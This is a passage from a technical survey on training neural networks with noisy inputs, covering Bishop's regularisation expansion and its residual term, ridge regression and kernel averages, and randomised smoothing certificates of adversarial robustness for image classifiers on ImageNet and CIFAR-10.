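where the average runs over the data and the noise. Bishop expands the network's output in powers of the noise:

f(x + ξ) = f(x) + ∇f·ξ + ½ ξᵀH_f ξ + …

Here H_f is the Hessian of the output with respect to the input, and Δf is its trace. Now subtract t, square and average over the noise. The square of ∇f·ξ averages to η²‖∇f‖². The cross term, twice the residual f − t times the quadratic term, averages to η²(f − t)Δf. To order η², the noisy error is therefore

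½ E[(f − t)²] + ½η² E[‖∇f‖²] + ½η² E[(f − t)Δf].

The middle part is the gradient term and the last part is the residual term.

Bishop's equation 11 gives the residual term at half this size. The factor ½ in the Taylor series should cancel the 2 that comes from squaring. For example, if f(x) = x² and t = 0, the exact noisy error exceeds the clean one by 3η²x² at order η². The gradient term contributes 2η²x², and the residual term, as written above, contributes the other η²x². Rifai and colleagues also obtain equal coefficients, and Bishop's own formula for the cross-entropy has the correct coefficient. The mistake does not affect his final penalty, because he drops the residual term.

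### Why Bishop drops the residual term

Unlike the gradient term, the residual term can be negative. If f lies above the target at some input, a sharp enough peak there makes (f − t)Δf arbitrarily negative. The approximate error therefore has no lower bound, and an algorithm that minimised it could produce ever sharper peaks. This problem comes entirely from truncating the series, because the exact noisy error is an average of squares and cannot be negative. Training on the residual term also takes a lot of computation, because its gradient involves third derivatives of the network.

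Bishop's way out starts from m(x), the average target at input x. Without noise, the squared error is smallest when f = m. A penalty of order η² moves the minimum by an amount of order η², so the new minimum has f = m + O(η²). Averaging the residual term over the targets at a given input replaces t with m, which leaves (f − m)Δf. At the minimum this is of order η², and the η² in front makes the whole term of order η⁴. Bishop neglects it and keeps

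½ E[(f − t)²] + ½η² E[‖∇f‖²].

Individual residuals may be large, as they are when the targets contain measurement error, but their average at each input has to be small. The penalty weights the squared gradient by the density of the data, so it flattens the function most where inputs are common.

The derivation requires noise small enough for the expansion to be accurate, enough data to determine the average target at each input well, and a network flexible enough to represent m closely. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, tie the accuracy of such expansions to the global smoothness of the network.

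Bishop repeats the argument for the cross-entropy, with f now a probability between 0 and 1. The penalty becomes

½η² E[‖∇f‖² / (f(1 − f))].

If f is the logistic function of a score a, then ∇f = f(1 − f)∇a, and the penalty equals ½η² E[f(1 − f)‖∇a‖²]. The penalty therefore acts mainly on uncertain predictions. For the same ∇a, an input with f = 0.5 contributes about 25 times as much as one with f = 0.99.

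### How the dropped term moves the minimum

This argument has a gap, because a term can be zero at a minimum and still move it. For example, (a − 1)² is smallest at a = 1, but adding ε(a − 1), which is zero there, moves the minimum to 1 − ε/2. The residual term has the same effect. It is zero at f = m, but near that point it changes in proportion to f − m unless Δm = 0. The shift is of order η², as large as the effect Bishop wants to describe.

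The size of the discrepancy can be calculated for t = sin x, with inputs spread evenly over many periods. *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, a 1992 conference paper by Reed, Marks and Oh, shows that when the training data cover the whole input space, noise replaces the target with its convolution with the noise density. For Gaussian noise, the best function is then exp(−η²/2) sin x, whereas minimising Bishop's penalised error gives sin x/(1 + η²). At η = 0.1, noise reduces the amplitude by 0.50% and the penalty reduces it by 0.99%. The ratio of the penalty's reduction to the noise's approaches two as η goes to zero, so the relative disagreement remains even when the noise is small. Restoring the residual term with its correct coefficient gives an amplitude of 1 − η²/2, which agrees with the exact answer to order η².

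The reason is visible in an exact identity. Let f̄(x) be the average of f(x + ξ) over the noise. At a fixed input and target,

½ E[(f(x + ξ) − t)²] = ½(f̄(x) − t)² + ½ Var[f(x + ξ)].

Training with noise pulls the local average f̄ towards the target, while Bishop's penalised error pulls the value f(x) towards it. For small noise, f̄ and f(x) differ by ½η²Δf. Reed and Marks (1999) interpret the Laplacian this way in *Jitter Calculations*, an appendix to their textbook, and conclude that noise forces the derivatives to be small and the local average to be close to the target. At the crest of a sine wave, the local average is lower than the crest, so a network trained with noise has a higher crest to compensate.

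Bishop's penalty gives the right minimum value of the noisy error to order η², but it can give the wrong minimising function. An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, reached the compatible conclusion that the penalties from input noise are related to those of standard regularisation but distinct from them. In An's simulations, input noise improved generalisation on both a regression and a classification problem, whereas weight noise helped only on the classification problem.

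The practical difference may be small. In Rifai and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the gradient penalty alone gave a test error of 1.31%, almost the same as input noise. On USPS, another set of handwritten digits, both gave 4.85%, against 5.74% for the plain network. These figures have no error bars, and two networks with equal test errors may compute different functions.

For some networks, one can calculate the local average without sampling. Reed and colleagues consider a single hidden layer whose units apply the Gaussian cumulative probability Φ to wᵀx − θ, followed by a linear output. Averaging over input noise divides the argument of each Φ by √(1 + η²‖w‖²). In their test with three hidden units, evaluating the scaled network took a few seconds, while averaging 2,000 noisy samples at each grid point took about 20 hours on a personal computer of the time. The root-mean-square difference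 between the two results was 0.0145. The scaling shrinks large weight vectors most, which resembles weight decay, where large weights are penalised.

### Linear networks and ridge regression

When f(x) = wᵀx, the second derivatives are zero and so is the residual term. The series stops, and the noisy error is exactly

½ E[(wᵀx − t)²] + ½η²‖w‖²

at any noise level. Statisticians call the minimisation of this sum ridge regression.

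For a linear model with slope w, a single input x of mean square 1 and targets t = x, the error is ½(w − 1)² + ½η²w², which is smallest at w = 1/(1 + η²). The best slope is 1 without noise and 0.8 with η = 0.5. In the second case, noise contributes 0.25 of the input's total mean square of 1.25, and the smaller slope reduces how much of that noise reaches the output.

Bishop also proposes a shortcut, which is to train as usual and then shift the weights once by −η²H⁻¹ times the gradient of the penalty, where H is the Hessian of the clean error with respect to the weights. In this example both H and the gradient equal 1, so the shift is −0.25 and the slope becomes 0.75. The exact slope is 0.8, and the difference of 0.05 comes from powers of η beyond the second. For a training set of n examples, Bishop's printed formula omits the factor 1/(2n) that his penalty contains.

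Shrinking the slope is harmful in this example because the error-free data already gave the correct slope. It can help when there are few examples and the targets are noisy. In *Asymptotic Theory for Regularization*, Koistinen studies a line through the origin fitted to n examples with inputs of unit mean square. If the true slope is w* and the targets contain independent errors of variance s², the best η² is approximately s²/(n w*²). For w* = s = 1 and n = 8, this is 0.125, a noise level of about 0.35. The expected gain falls as 1/n².

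The gain can disappear when a linear model is fitted to a nonlinear relationship. Koistinen draws inputs uniformly between 0.5 and about 1.43 and sets the targets to 8 − 5/x plus a moderate error. For large n, any positive ridge penalty then makes the predictions worse. Input noise does too, because it is equivalent to a ridge penalty for a linear network.

### Finite training sets

With a finite training set and an unrestricted function, one can find the exact optimum without a Taylor expansion. A noisy input z might have come from any training input xᵢ, but nearby ones are more likely. The best prediction weights each target by the probability that its example produced z:

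f(z) = Σᵢ tᵢ p_η(z − xᵢ) / Σᵢ p_η(z − xᵢ),

where p_η is the noise density. Koistinen and Holmstrom, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, identify this as the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a standard method of smoothing data with a kernel. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs*, derive the same average from Bayes' rule. They show that the convolution formula is an approximation for evenly distributed inputs, which holds away from the edges of their range.

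Suppose there are two training examples, with target 0 at x = 0 and target 1 at x = 1. Bishop's penalised error on these examples is zero for any function that passes through both points with zero slope, whatever it does between them. Rifai and colleagues make the same objection to gradient penalties: they guarantee flatness only for infinitesimal moves away from a training example. Noise fixes the function everywhere. For Gaussian noise the optimum is

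f(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z − ½)/η²)).

At η = 0.5 the function rises gently from 0.12 at the first example to 0.88 at the second, with a slope of 1 halfway between them. At η = 0.1 it is almost flat near each example and has a slope of 25 halfway. As η shrinks further, it approaches a step function that gives every input the target of its nearest training example. Very small noise on sparse data therefore favours abrupt changes between examples, even though noise is usually described as smoothing the function.

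Real networks have limited flexibility and train on finitely many noise draws, so they may not reach this optimum. Koistinen and Holmstrom compared ordinary training, training with noise and the kernel average itself on simulated data. In the regression task they added noise to the targets as well as the inputs, which leaves the formula for the optimum unchanged. The regression scores below are mean squared distances from the true function, and the classification scores are error rates.

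| Task and number of examples | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Kernel average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, 40 | 0.0218 | 0.0104 | 0.0045 |
| Regression, 80 | 0.0076 | 0.0053 | 0.0025 |
| Classification, 44 | 28.1% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| Classification, 176 | 21.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |

Noise helped in every case, though Koistinen and Holmstrom acknowledge that they chose favourable conditions for the regression task. In regression, the kernel average did even better. In classification, where the lowest possible error rate was 11.6%, the networks trained with noise did slightly better than the kernel average, so departing from the unrestricted optimum did not harm them there.

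### Noise in hidden layers

In 2020, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the analysis to networks with Gaussian noise in the inputs and in the activations of every hidden layer. Let J_k be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the activations of layer k, where layer 0 is the input. Let H_L be the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. Their penalty is

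½ Σₖ σₖ² E[tr(J_kᵀ H_L J_k)],

with σₖ the noise level in layer k. For half the squared error H_L is the identity matrix, so each layer contributes ½σₖ² times the sum of the squared entries of J_k. With noise in the input alone, this is Bishop's penalty.

For classification, Camuto and colleagues give a formula that keeps only the diagonal entries of H_L, and its value can differ considerably from the trace. For example, if two classes each have probability ½ and the noise raises both scores equally, the probabilities do not change and the trace is zero, but the diagonal formula gives a positive penalty.

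The penalty is exact for a linearised network with squared error, so the residual term that Bishop dropped belongs, with all the higher-order terms, to what Camuto and colleagues call the remainder. They estimated this remainder from 1,000 noise draws in networks with six layers of 256 units. It was smaller than the penalty in each of 250 random initialisations, at noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and stayed smaller on average over the first 100 training steps. A remainder smaller than the penalty can still be substantial. Better evidence comes from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, on which networks trained with the penalty and networks trained with noise of variance 0.1 had similar test losses throughout training.

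The penalty acts more strongly on later layers. By the chain rule, the derivatives of layer k with respect to the layer before it enter J₀ to J_{k−1}, so noise in k different places penalises them. Layers near the output should therefore become the smoothest. In six-layer ReLU networks trained with noise, the size of the weight matrices fell towards the output, while networks trained without noise showed no such pattern. The task was to fit sums of sine waves, and noise made the networks learn fewer of the high frequencies. The targets contained those frequencies, so the noise suppressed real detail as well as any overfitting.

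### Noise along the data surface

Isotropic noise perturbs an input in directions in which real data may never vary. Many researchers suppose that images and other high-dimensional data lie close to a curved surface, or manifold, of much lower dimension. If the surface has 10 dimensions in a 784-dimensional pixel space, only about 1.3% of the noise variance lies along it. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, propose noise that follows the surface instead.

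Their simplest method projects Gaussian noise onto the tangent plane, the flat space that touches the surface at the training input. To second order, and without the residual term, the penalty is ½σ² times the squared length of the component of ∇f in this plane. It therefore doesn't limit how fast the network's output changes perpendicular to the surface. Jacobsen and colleagues repeat Bishop's halved coefficient in their expansion, but they too drop the residual term, because they assume that the network fits every training target.

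A large step in the tangent plane still moves the input off a curved surface. Geodesic noise avoids this by moving the input along the shortest path within the surface, and Brownian noise moves it in many small random steps on the surface. Jacobsen and colleagues tested all three methods on surfaces in three dimensions, mostly with 200 training points. The table gives the mean squared error relative to training without noise, at the best noise level for each method, with standard errors over five runs.

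| Surface | Isotropic noise | Tangent noise | Geodesic noise | Brownian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss roll | 1.00 ± 0.19 | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.47 ± 0.06 | 0.46 ± 0.06 |
| Sphere | 0.91 ± 0.10 | 0.98 ± 0.14 | 1.00 ± 0.16 | 1.00 ± 0.16 |
| Deformed sphere | 1.08 ± 0.26 | 1.10 ± 0.23 | 1.00 ± 0.25 | 0.92 ± 0.23 |
| Thin ring | 1.24 ± 0.24 | 1.13 ± 0.24 | 1.10 ± 0.21 | 1.13 ± 0.18 |

Only the Swiss roll, a sheet rolled into a spiral, shows a clear benefit. Points on neighbouring turns are close in space but far apart along the sheet, and their targets can differ greatly. Isotropic noise mixes those targets, as the kernel average predicts, while noise along the sheet keeps them apart. On the other surfaces, including two not shown, the differences are within the standard errors.

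The method needs a description of the surface. Jacobsen and colleagues had explicit formulas for most of their surfaces and a known deformation of a sphere for another. For images, one would have to estimate the surface from the data. Jacobsen and colleagues leave that case and higher dimensions to future work.

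## The Gaussian certificate for image classifiers

Training with noisy inputs usually makes a network smoother, but it doesn't prove that any single prediction will stay the same under attack. Randomised smoothing provides a proof by also adding noise at prediction time. It turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. For an input x, g returns the class that f gives most often for x + U, where U is Gaussian noise of level σ.

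Let A be the class that the classifier f returns most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input, and let p_A be its probability under the noise. Let p_B be the probability of the runner-up, B. Each probability is the Gaussian average of a function that equals 1 where f returns that class and 0 elsewhere. If A is the correct class, 1 − p_A is the Gaussian-expected 0-1 loss.

When p_A is close to 1, a small change δ to the input should not alter the winner, because the noise distributions around x and x + δ overlap heavily. The certificate gives a certified radius R such that the winner stays the same for every δ with Euclidean length ‖δ‖ < R.

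### Two earlier guarantees

Lecuyer and colleagues (2019) proposed the method and used it to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their proof comes from differential privacy, the study of how much a randomised procedure can reveal about its input. Under Gaussian noise, moving the input by δ raises the probability of any output from p to at most e^β p + γ, with

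γ = 1.25 exp(−σ²β²/2‖δ‖²),

for any β between 0 and 1. Applying this to A in one direction and to B in the other shows that A stays ahead if

p_A > e^(2β) p_B + (1 + e^β)γ.

The certified radius is the largest ‖δ‖ that satisfies this condition for some β.

Li and colleagues (2018) obtained a stronger guarantee from the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ, indexed by an order α. For two Gaussians whose centres are δ apart, it equals α‖δ‖²/2σ², and applying f to both cannot increase it. For the winning class to change, the divergence must reach a threshold, which Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, write as

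−log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M), with M = [(p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α))/2]^(1/(1−α)).

The answer is safe as long as α‖δ‖²/2σ² stays below this threshold for some α.

Both guarantees are valid but certify smaller radii than they could. For p_A = 0.99, p_B = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the first gives a radius of 0.28 and the second 0.95. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that the largest radius that can be guaranteed from these values is 1.16.

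### The worst case is a half-space

The proof takes a fixed change δ and assumes only that f returns A with probability p_A under the noise around x. Among all classifiers that meet this condition, it finds the one that returns A least often under the noise around x + δ.

Moving the centre of the noise from x to x + δ multiplies the probability density at a point z by

exp[(δᵀ(z − x) − ½‖δ‖²)/σ²].

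This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. Points further along δ become more likely, and points further back become less likely. The classifier that loses the most probability therefore returns A on the points furthest back, which form the half-space

δᵀ(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The threshold on the right gives the half-space a probability of exactly p_A around x.

No other region S with probability p_A around x loses more than the half-space. The part of S outside the half-space and the part of the half-space outside S are equally likely around x. The part of S lies beyond the threshold, where the density ratio is higher, so S is at least as likely as the half-space around x + δ. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test between two hypotheses.

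Around x + δ, the noisy input's component along δ has shifted by ‖δ‖, so the half-space has probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The same argument in the opposite direction shows that the probability of B is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Class A stays ahead as long as the first expression exceeds the second, which means

‖δ‖ < R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

With p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 2.326σ. At σ = 0.5 this is 1.16. The proof also bounds the probability of A within this radius. It is at least 0.91 after a change of length 0.5, and at least 0.63 after a change of length 1.

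Cohen and colleagues also show that this radius cannot be improved if we know only the class probabilities. For every δ longer than R, some base classifier has the same class probabilities at x, but its smoothed version predicts a different class at x + δ. For a two-class linear classifier, the radius is exact. If x lies at distance a from the boundary, then p_A = Φ(a/σ), and the formula gives R = a.

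For a particular nonlinear classifier, the true radius can be much larger than the certified one. Suppose a classifier on the line returns class 2 between −0.613 and 0.613 and class 1 everywhere else, and let σ = 1. At x = 0, class 1 has a probability of 0.54, which certifies a radius of 0.1. But class 1 is even more likely at every other point, so the smoothed classifier always returns class 1. Certificates that also measure the gradient of the class probability, covered in the next section, can close some of the gap between the certified and true radius.

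### A proof from the slope of the probability

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derive the same radius from a limit on how fast the class probabilities can change. Let q(x) be the smoothed probability of a class, strictly between 0 and 1, and let h equal 1 where f returns that class and 0 elsewhere. By Stein's lemma, the slope of q along a unit vector u is

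E[h(x + U) Z]/σ, with Z = uᵀU/σ.

Here Z is a standard normal variable. The average of h is fixed at q, so the slope is greatest when h equals 1 on the largest values of Z, those above −Φ⁻¹(q). The average of hZ is then φ(Φ⁻¹(q)), so the slope of q is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(q))/σ.

The derivative of Φ⁻¹ at q is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(q)), which cancels the numerator. The transformed probability Φ⁻¹(q(x)) therefore changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. A change δ lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises the transformed probability of any other class by at most the same amount, which gives the radius R again.

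The transformation makes the result sharp. The untransformed probability has a slope of at most φ(0)/σ, or about 0.4/σ. With two classes, p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, this slope bound alone would certify a radius of 0.61 instead of 1.16. Even at p_A = 1, it would certify a radius of only about 1.25σ.

The first proof compares probabilities and the second differentiates only the smoothed probability, so neither uses a Taylor expansion. The result therefore holds at any noise level and for any base classifier, including one that is not differentiable or gives random answers. The second-order approximation would miss jumps in the classifier's output and give p_A = 1, and so an infinite radius, at any point off the decision boundary.

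### Estimating the radius by sampling

Since no practical formula gives p_A for a deep network, Cohen and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the image, run f on each, and pick the most frequent class.
2. Draw 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many f assigns to that class.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the probability of the class.
4. If p is above ½, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

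The second step needs new draws because the most frequent class in the first batch probably appeared there slightly more often than its true probability would predict. If the first batch gives the wrong class, the bound will usually be below ½ and the procedure will abstain.

The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. For a count of k, this is the probability p at which a count of k or more would occur with a small chance α. A true probability below p would make such a count even less likely, so the bound exceeds the true probability in at most a fraction α of runs. Cohen and colleagues set α = 0.001, which gives 99.9% confidence in each certificate.

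The last step bounds the runner-up's probability by 1 − p, as if all the remaining votes went to a single class. On real images they mostly do. When they don't, the certified radius is smaller than the theorem allows. With p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, for example, it is 0.25σ instead of 0.77σ.

Suppose f assigns 99,000 of the 100,000 copies to the winning class. The Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.989, and at σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.145, close to the 1.163 it would be if the probability were known to be 0.99. With 990 of 1,000 copies, the bound falls to 0.976 and the radius to 0.99.

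The number of copies, n, limits the radius even when all of them receive the same class. In that case the bound p satisfies pⁿ = α, so p = α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, p is 0.999931 and the radius is 3.81σ. Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 draws, but their formula gives about 218,000. A radius of 5σ would take 24 million. In practice, certifying a much larger radius therefore requires a higher noise level.

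Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer draws. With 100 draws per image on ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the prediction procedure took 0.15 seconds per image, returned the correct class for 65% of images and abstained on 12%. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius cannot change the smoothed classifier's answer, but can make the procedure abstain by bringing the top two classes close to a tie.

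### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

To test the method, Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 classifier on noisy ImageNet images at each of three noise levels. They certified 500 test images at the noise level used in training. The table gives the certified accuracy, the percentage of images classified correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. At radius 0, this is the ordinary accuracy of the smoothed classifier.

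| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

The zeros follow from the cap of 3.81σ on the certified radius, which is 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 1.9 at σ = 0.5. In their summary table, Cohen and colleagues attribute the 19% at radius 2 to σ = 0.5, but the figure belongs to σ = 1, because σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius that large.

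An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 150,528 colour values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A certified change of length 0.5 could alter one of these values by half its range, or all of them by a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Noise at σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 97, almost 200 times the certified change, but it is rarely in the direction an attacker would choose.

Before 2019, most certification methods analysed the network itself, often layer by layer, and did not scale to ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with one of these methods, by Wong and colleagues, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. With the same small network architecture, smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii, but its guarantees carry the 0.1% risk of error, while Wong's are certain.

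### Why the base classifier must cope with noise

The theorem holds for any classifier f, but the radius is positive only if f usually returns the same class under the noise. If f is a network trained on clean images, nearly every noisy image that the smoothed classifier passes to it at practical noise levels is unlike its training data.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compares base classifiers trained with and without noise, at σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the sampling procedure certified 41.4% of images at radius 0.5 when the base classifier had trained with noise, and 0.8% when it had not. On ImageNet, with a different network from Cohen's, the figures were 45.4% and 0.2%.

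Training with noise lowers the Gaussian-expected cross-entropy, which has a direct link to the certificate. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability F(x), and let L_σ be the average of −log F(x + U). Because the logarithm is concave, the average of F(x + U) is at least exp(−L_σ). The slope argument holds for any function between 0 and 1, so it applies to this average too. If we smooth the network's probabilities instead of its votes, the correct class keeps more than half the average probability within a radius of at least

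σΦ⁻¹(exp(−L_σ)).

The bound is positive when L_σ is below log 2, or about 0.69, and equals 1.31σ when L_σ = 0.1. It uses the exact Gaussian average, so it doesn't depend on the size of the remainder. Cohen and colleagues use the same inequality to justify training with noisy images and cross-entropy. They also found that the noise level in training should match the one in certification, and that too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

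### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

In adversarial training, each training step first looks for a small change to the input that raises the loss and then trains on the changed input. Salman and colleagues adapted this to the smoothed classifier. Their attack maximises

−log E[F(x′ + U)]

over inputs x′ close to x. Cohen and colleagues had attacked the average loss, E[−log F(x′ + U)], with little success.

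The order of the logarithm and the average makes a large difference. Suppose F is 0.98 for half the draws and 0.02 for the other half, so the average probability is 0.5. If an attacker lowers the 0.02 to 0.0002, the average loss more than doubles, from 1.97 to 4.27, but the average probability falls only to 0.49. An attack on the average loss can therefore raise it mainly on draws that the network already gets wrong, which hardly affects the smoothed prediction.

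During training, the attack uses one to eight noise draws per image. The network then trains on copies of the attacked image with the same noise added. Salman and colleagues also considered estimating the gradient with Stein's lemma, which would let them attack the vote without differentiating the network. That attack was weak, probably because its gradient estimates vary too much.

Adversarial training gives no guarantee by itself, but the resulting network can still be certified in the same way. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy because it does not prepare the network for the noise.

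### Removing the noise before classification

Another way to cope with noise is denoised smoothing, which Salman et al. proposed in 2020. A denoiser cleans each noisy image before it goes to an ordinary classifier. The denoiser and the classifier together form one base classifier, so the theorem applies without change.

Carlini and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models are image generators that learn to remove Gaussian noise, and a single denoising step is enough. Both the denoiser and the classifier can be existing models not trained for certification.

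*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) evaluated this approach on ImageNet with a diffusion model of 552 million weights and a classifier of 305 million. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1, and ordinary accuracy was 74.4%. The certified accuracies are well above the 49% and 37% reported in 2019, even with only 10,000 draws per image. Denoising may not account for the whole gain, because the models are also much larger than ResNet-50. The comparison omits σ = 0.25, at which Cohen and colleagues had their best result for radius 0.5.

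### Choosing the noise level for each image

With a single noise level σ for all images, low noise cannot certify large radii and high noise lowers accuracy at small radii. Choosing σ separately for each image to avoid this trade-off can invalidate the certificate. If the rule picks σ = 0.25 at x and σ = 1 at x + δ, the two predictions come from different smoothed classifiers, so the value of p_A at σ = 0.25 gives no guarantee about the prediction at x + δ.

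Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate remains valid where the chosen noise level stays constant. In their method, a first smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list, and the usual sampling procedure certifies a radius within which this choice does not change. A second smoothed classifier then labels the image at the chosen σ and certifies its own radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two. Each certificate fails with probability at most α/2, so the chance that either fails is at most α.

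The extra classifier raised the average time per CIFAR-10 image from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds. The table compares the ImageNet results with those of the diffusion denoiser at fixed noise levels and with those of Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin that picks the largest noise level that can certify an image. The table's figures are percentages of images.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
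|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues report that dual smoothing achieves relative gains over Multiscale of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5. However, a fixed noise level of 0.5 does better than dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.5, and a fixed level of 1 does better at radius 2. The advantage of dual smoothing on ImageNet is that one system covers the whole range of radii, with accuracy close to that of the σ = 0.5 model at small radii and some certificates at radius 2.

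### Attempts to avoid the sampling cost

In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Some later methods stop the sampling early. Voracek (2024), for example, uses confidence bounds that remain valid as samples accumulate, so sampling can stop once the evidence is sufficient. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, this reduced the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds, while certified accuracy at radius 0.5 barely changed, from 45.4% to 45.6%.

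Other methods replace the noisy runs with a prediction of their outcome. Bhardwaj and colleagues (2024) train a second network to predict how many votes each class would receive. Their method takes 6.2 seconds per ImageNet image, but preparing the training data beforehand takes up to 190 hours. The radius is only as reliable as the second network's predictions, and the method has no formal guarantee.

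Lin and colleagues' method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, runs the network only once. It treats the network's internal features as linear functions of the noise, which makes the class scores approximately Gaussian, and adds an estimate of the uncertainty in the last layer's weights. It then replaces the distribution of the class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family for random probabilities that sum to one. Drawing 100,000 samples from this distribution takes little compute. The method counts the samples in which the leading class has the highest probability, then computes a Clopper–Pearson bound and a radius as before.

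The time per image fell to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, the time for one CIFAR-10 network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds.

However, the confidence bound now applies to the Dirichlet distribution instead of the network's actual votes. Lin and colleagues bound the error of the Dirichlet step when the scores vary little, but not the error from treating the features as linear. For example, a network could be constant very close to x and return another class everywhere else. Its derivatives at x would be zero, so the linear model would predict that noise has no effect, even though almost every noisy copy would receive the other class.

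Their results suggest that this error is large in practice. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires p_A to be at least 0.84. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, Laplace-bridged smoothing gives a correct prediction with at least this radius for 81.1% of images. Direct sampling of such networks does so for only 0.8%, and with 100,000 draws its lower bound on p_A is typically within half a percentage point of the observed share of votes. The approximation therefore appears to overstate p_A for most images. Its radii should not be ranked alongside sampled certificates, because the theorem covers only the latter.

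### Why discarding noisy samples is unsafe

A system may also discard some noisy copies, such as those on which the network is unsure, and count votes only among the rest. Khilji and colleagues show that using the resulting vote share in the radius formula can certify a false radius. If a filter keeps one copy in ten and 90% of those receive class A, the share is 0.9, but the probability that a noisy copy is both kept and assigned to A is only 0.09. The proof applies to this joint probability. The share is that probability divided by the probability of being kept, which can itself change as the input moves.

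Their simplest example has one input coordinate and σ = 1. The network returns class 0 for negative inputs and class 1 for positive ones, and the filter keeps only inputs below −1 or above 1, where the network's confidence exceeds 0.9. At x = −0.1, class 0 receives 57.6% of the votes from the noisy copies that the filter keeps, for which the formula gives a radius of 0.191. But by symmetry, the filtered classifier changes its answer at 0, which is only 0.1 away.

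The remedy is to count discarded copies in the total. In the example, a noisy copy is kept and assigned to class 0 with probability 0.184, and to class 1 with probability 0.136. The inverse normal values are −0.9 and −1.1, so the radius is half their difference, or exactly 0.1. The correction leaves the filtered classifier's predictions unchanged and needs no extra runs of the network. However, it needs a separate upper bound on the runner-up's probability, because the leading class may have a probability below ½.

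The shortcut is valid if the filter keeps a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. For an arbitrary filter, the vote shares alone guarantee no positive radius. Khilji and colleagues also found the problem in AuditVotes, a released method with a confidence filter. Its labels changed inside radii calculated from the vote shares.

Counting discarded copies can certify a smaller radius than necessary. In another example, the filter keeps two narrow parallel bands, and the true distance to a change of answer is 0.1. The corrected count certifies a radius of 0.041, while the shortcut gives 0.119, which is too large. Khilji and colleagues obtain a valid radius of 0.095 by proving that the noise left after filtering is no more spread out in any direction than the original noise. Their proof depends on the shape of the filter, while the corrected count works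 for any fixed filter.

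## Certificates that use gradients, and the limits set by dimension

Cohen and colleagues' radius is the largest that can be guaranteed from the class probabilities alone, so certifying a larger radius requires another measurement of the classifier. In 2020, two groups worked out how to use the gradient of the smoothed probability, but the gain for Euclidean distance was small. Extra measurements matter more against attacks that change every pixel slightly, because certificates based only on class probabilities become weak against these attacks as the number of pixels grows.

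### The curvature of a smoothed probability

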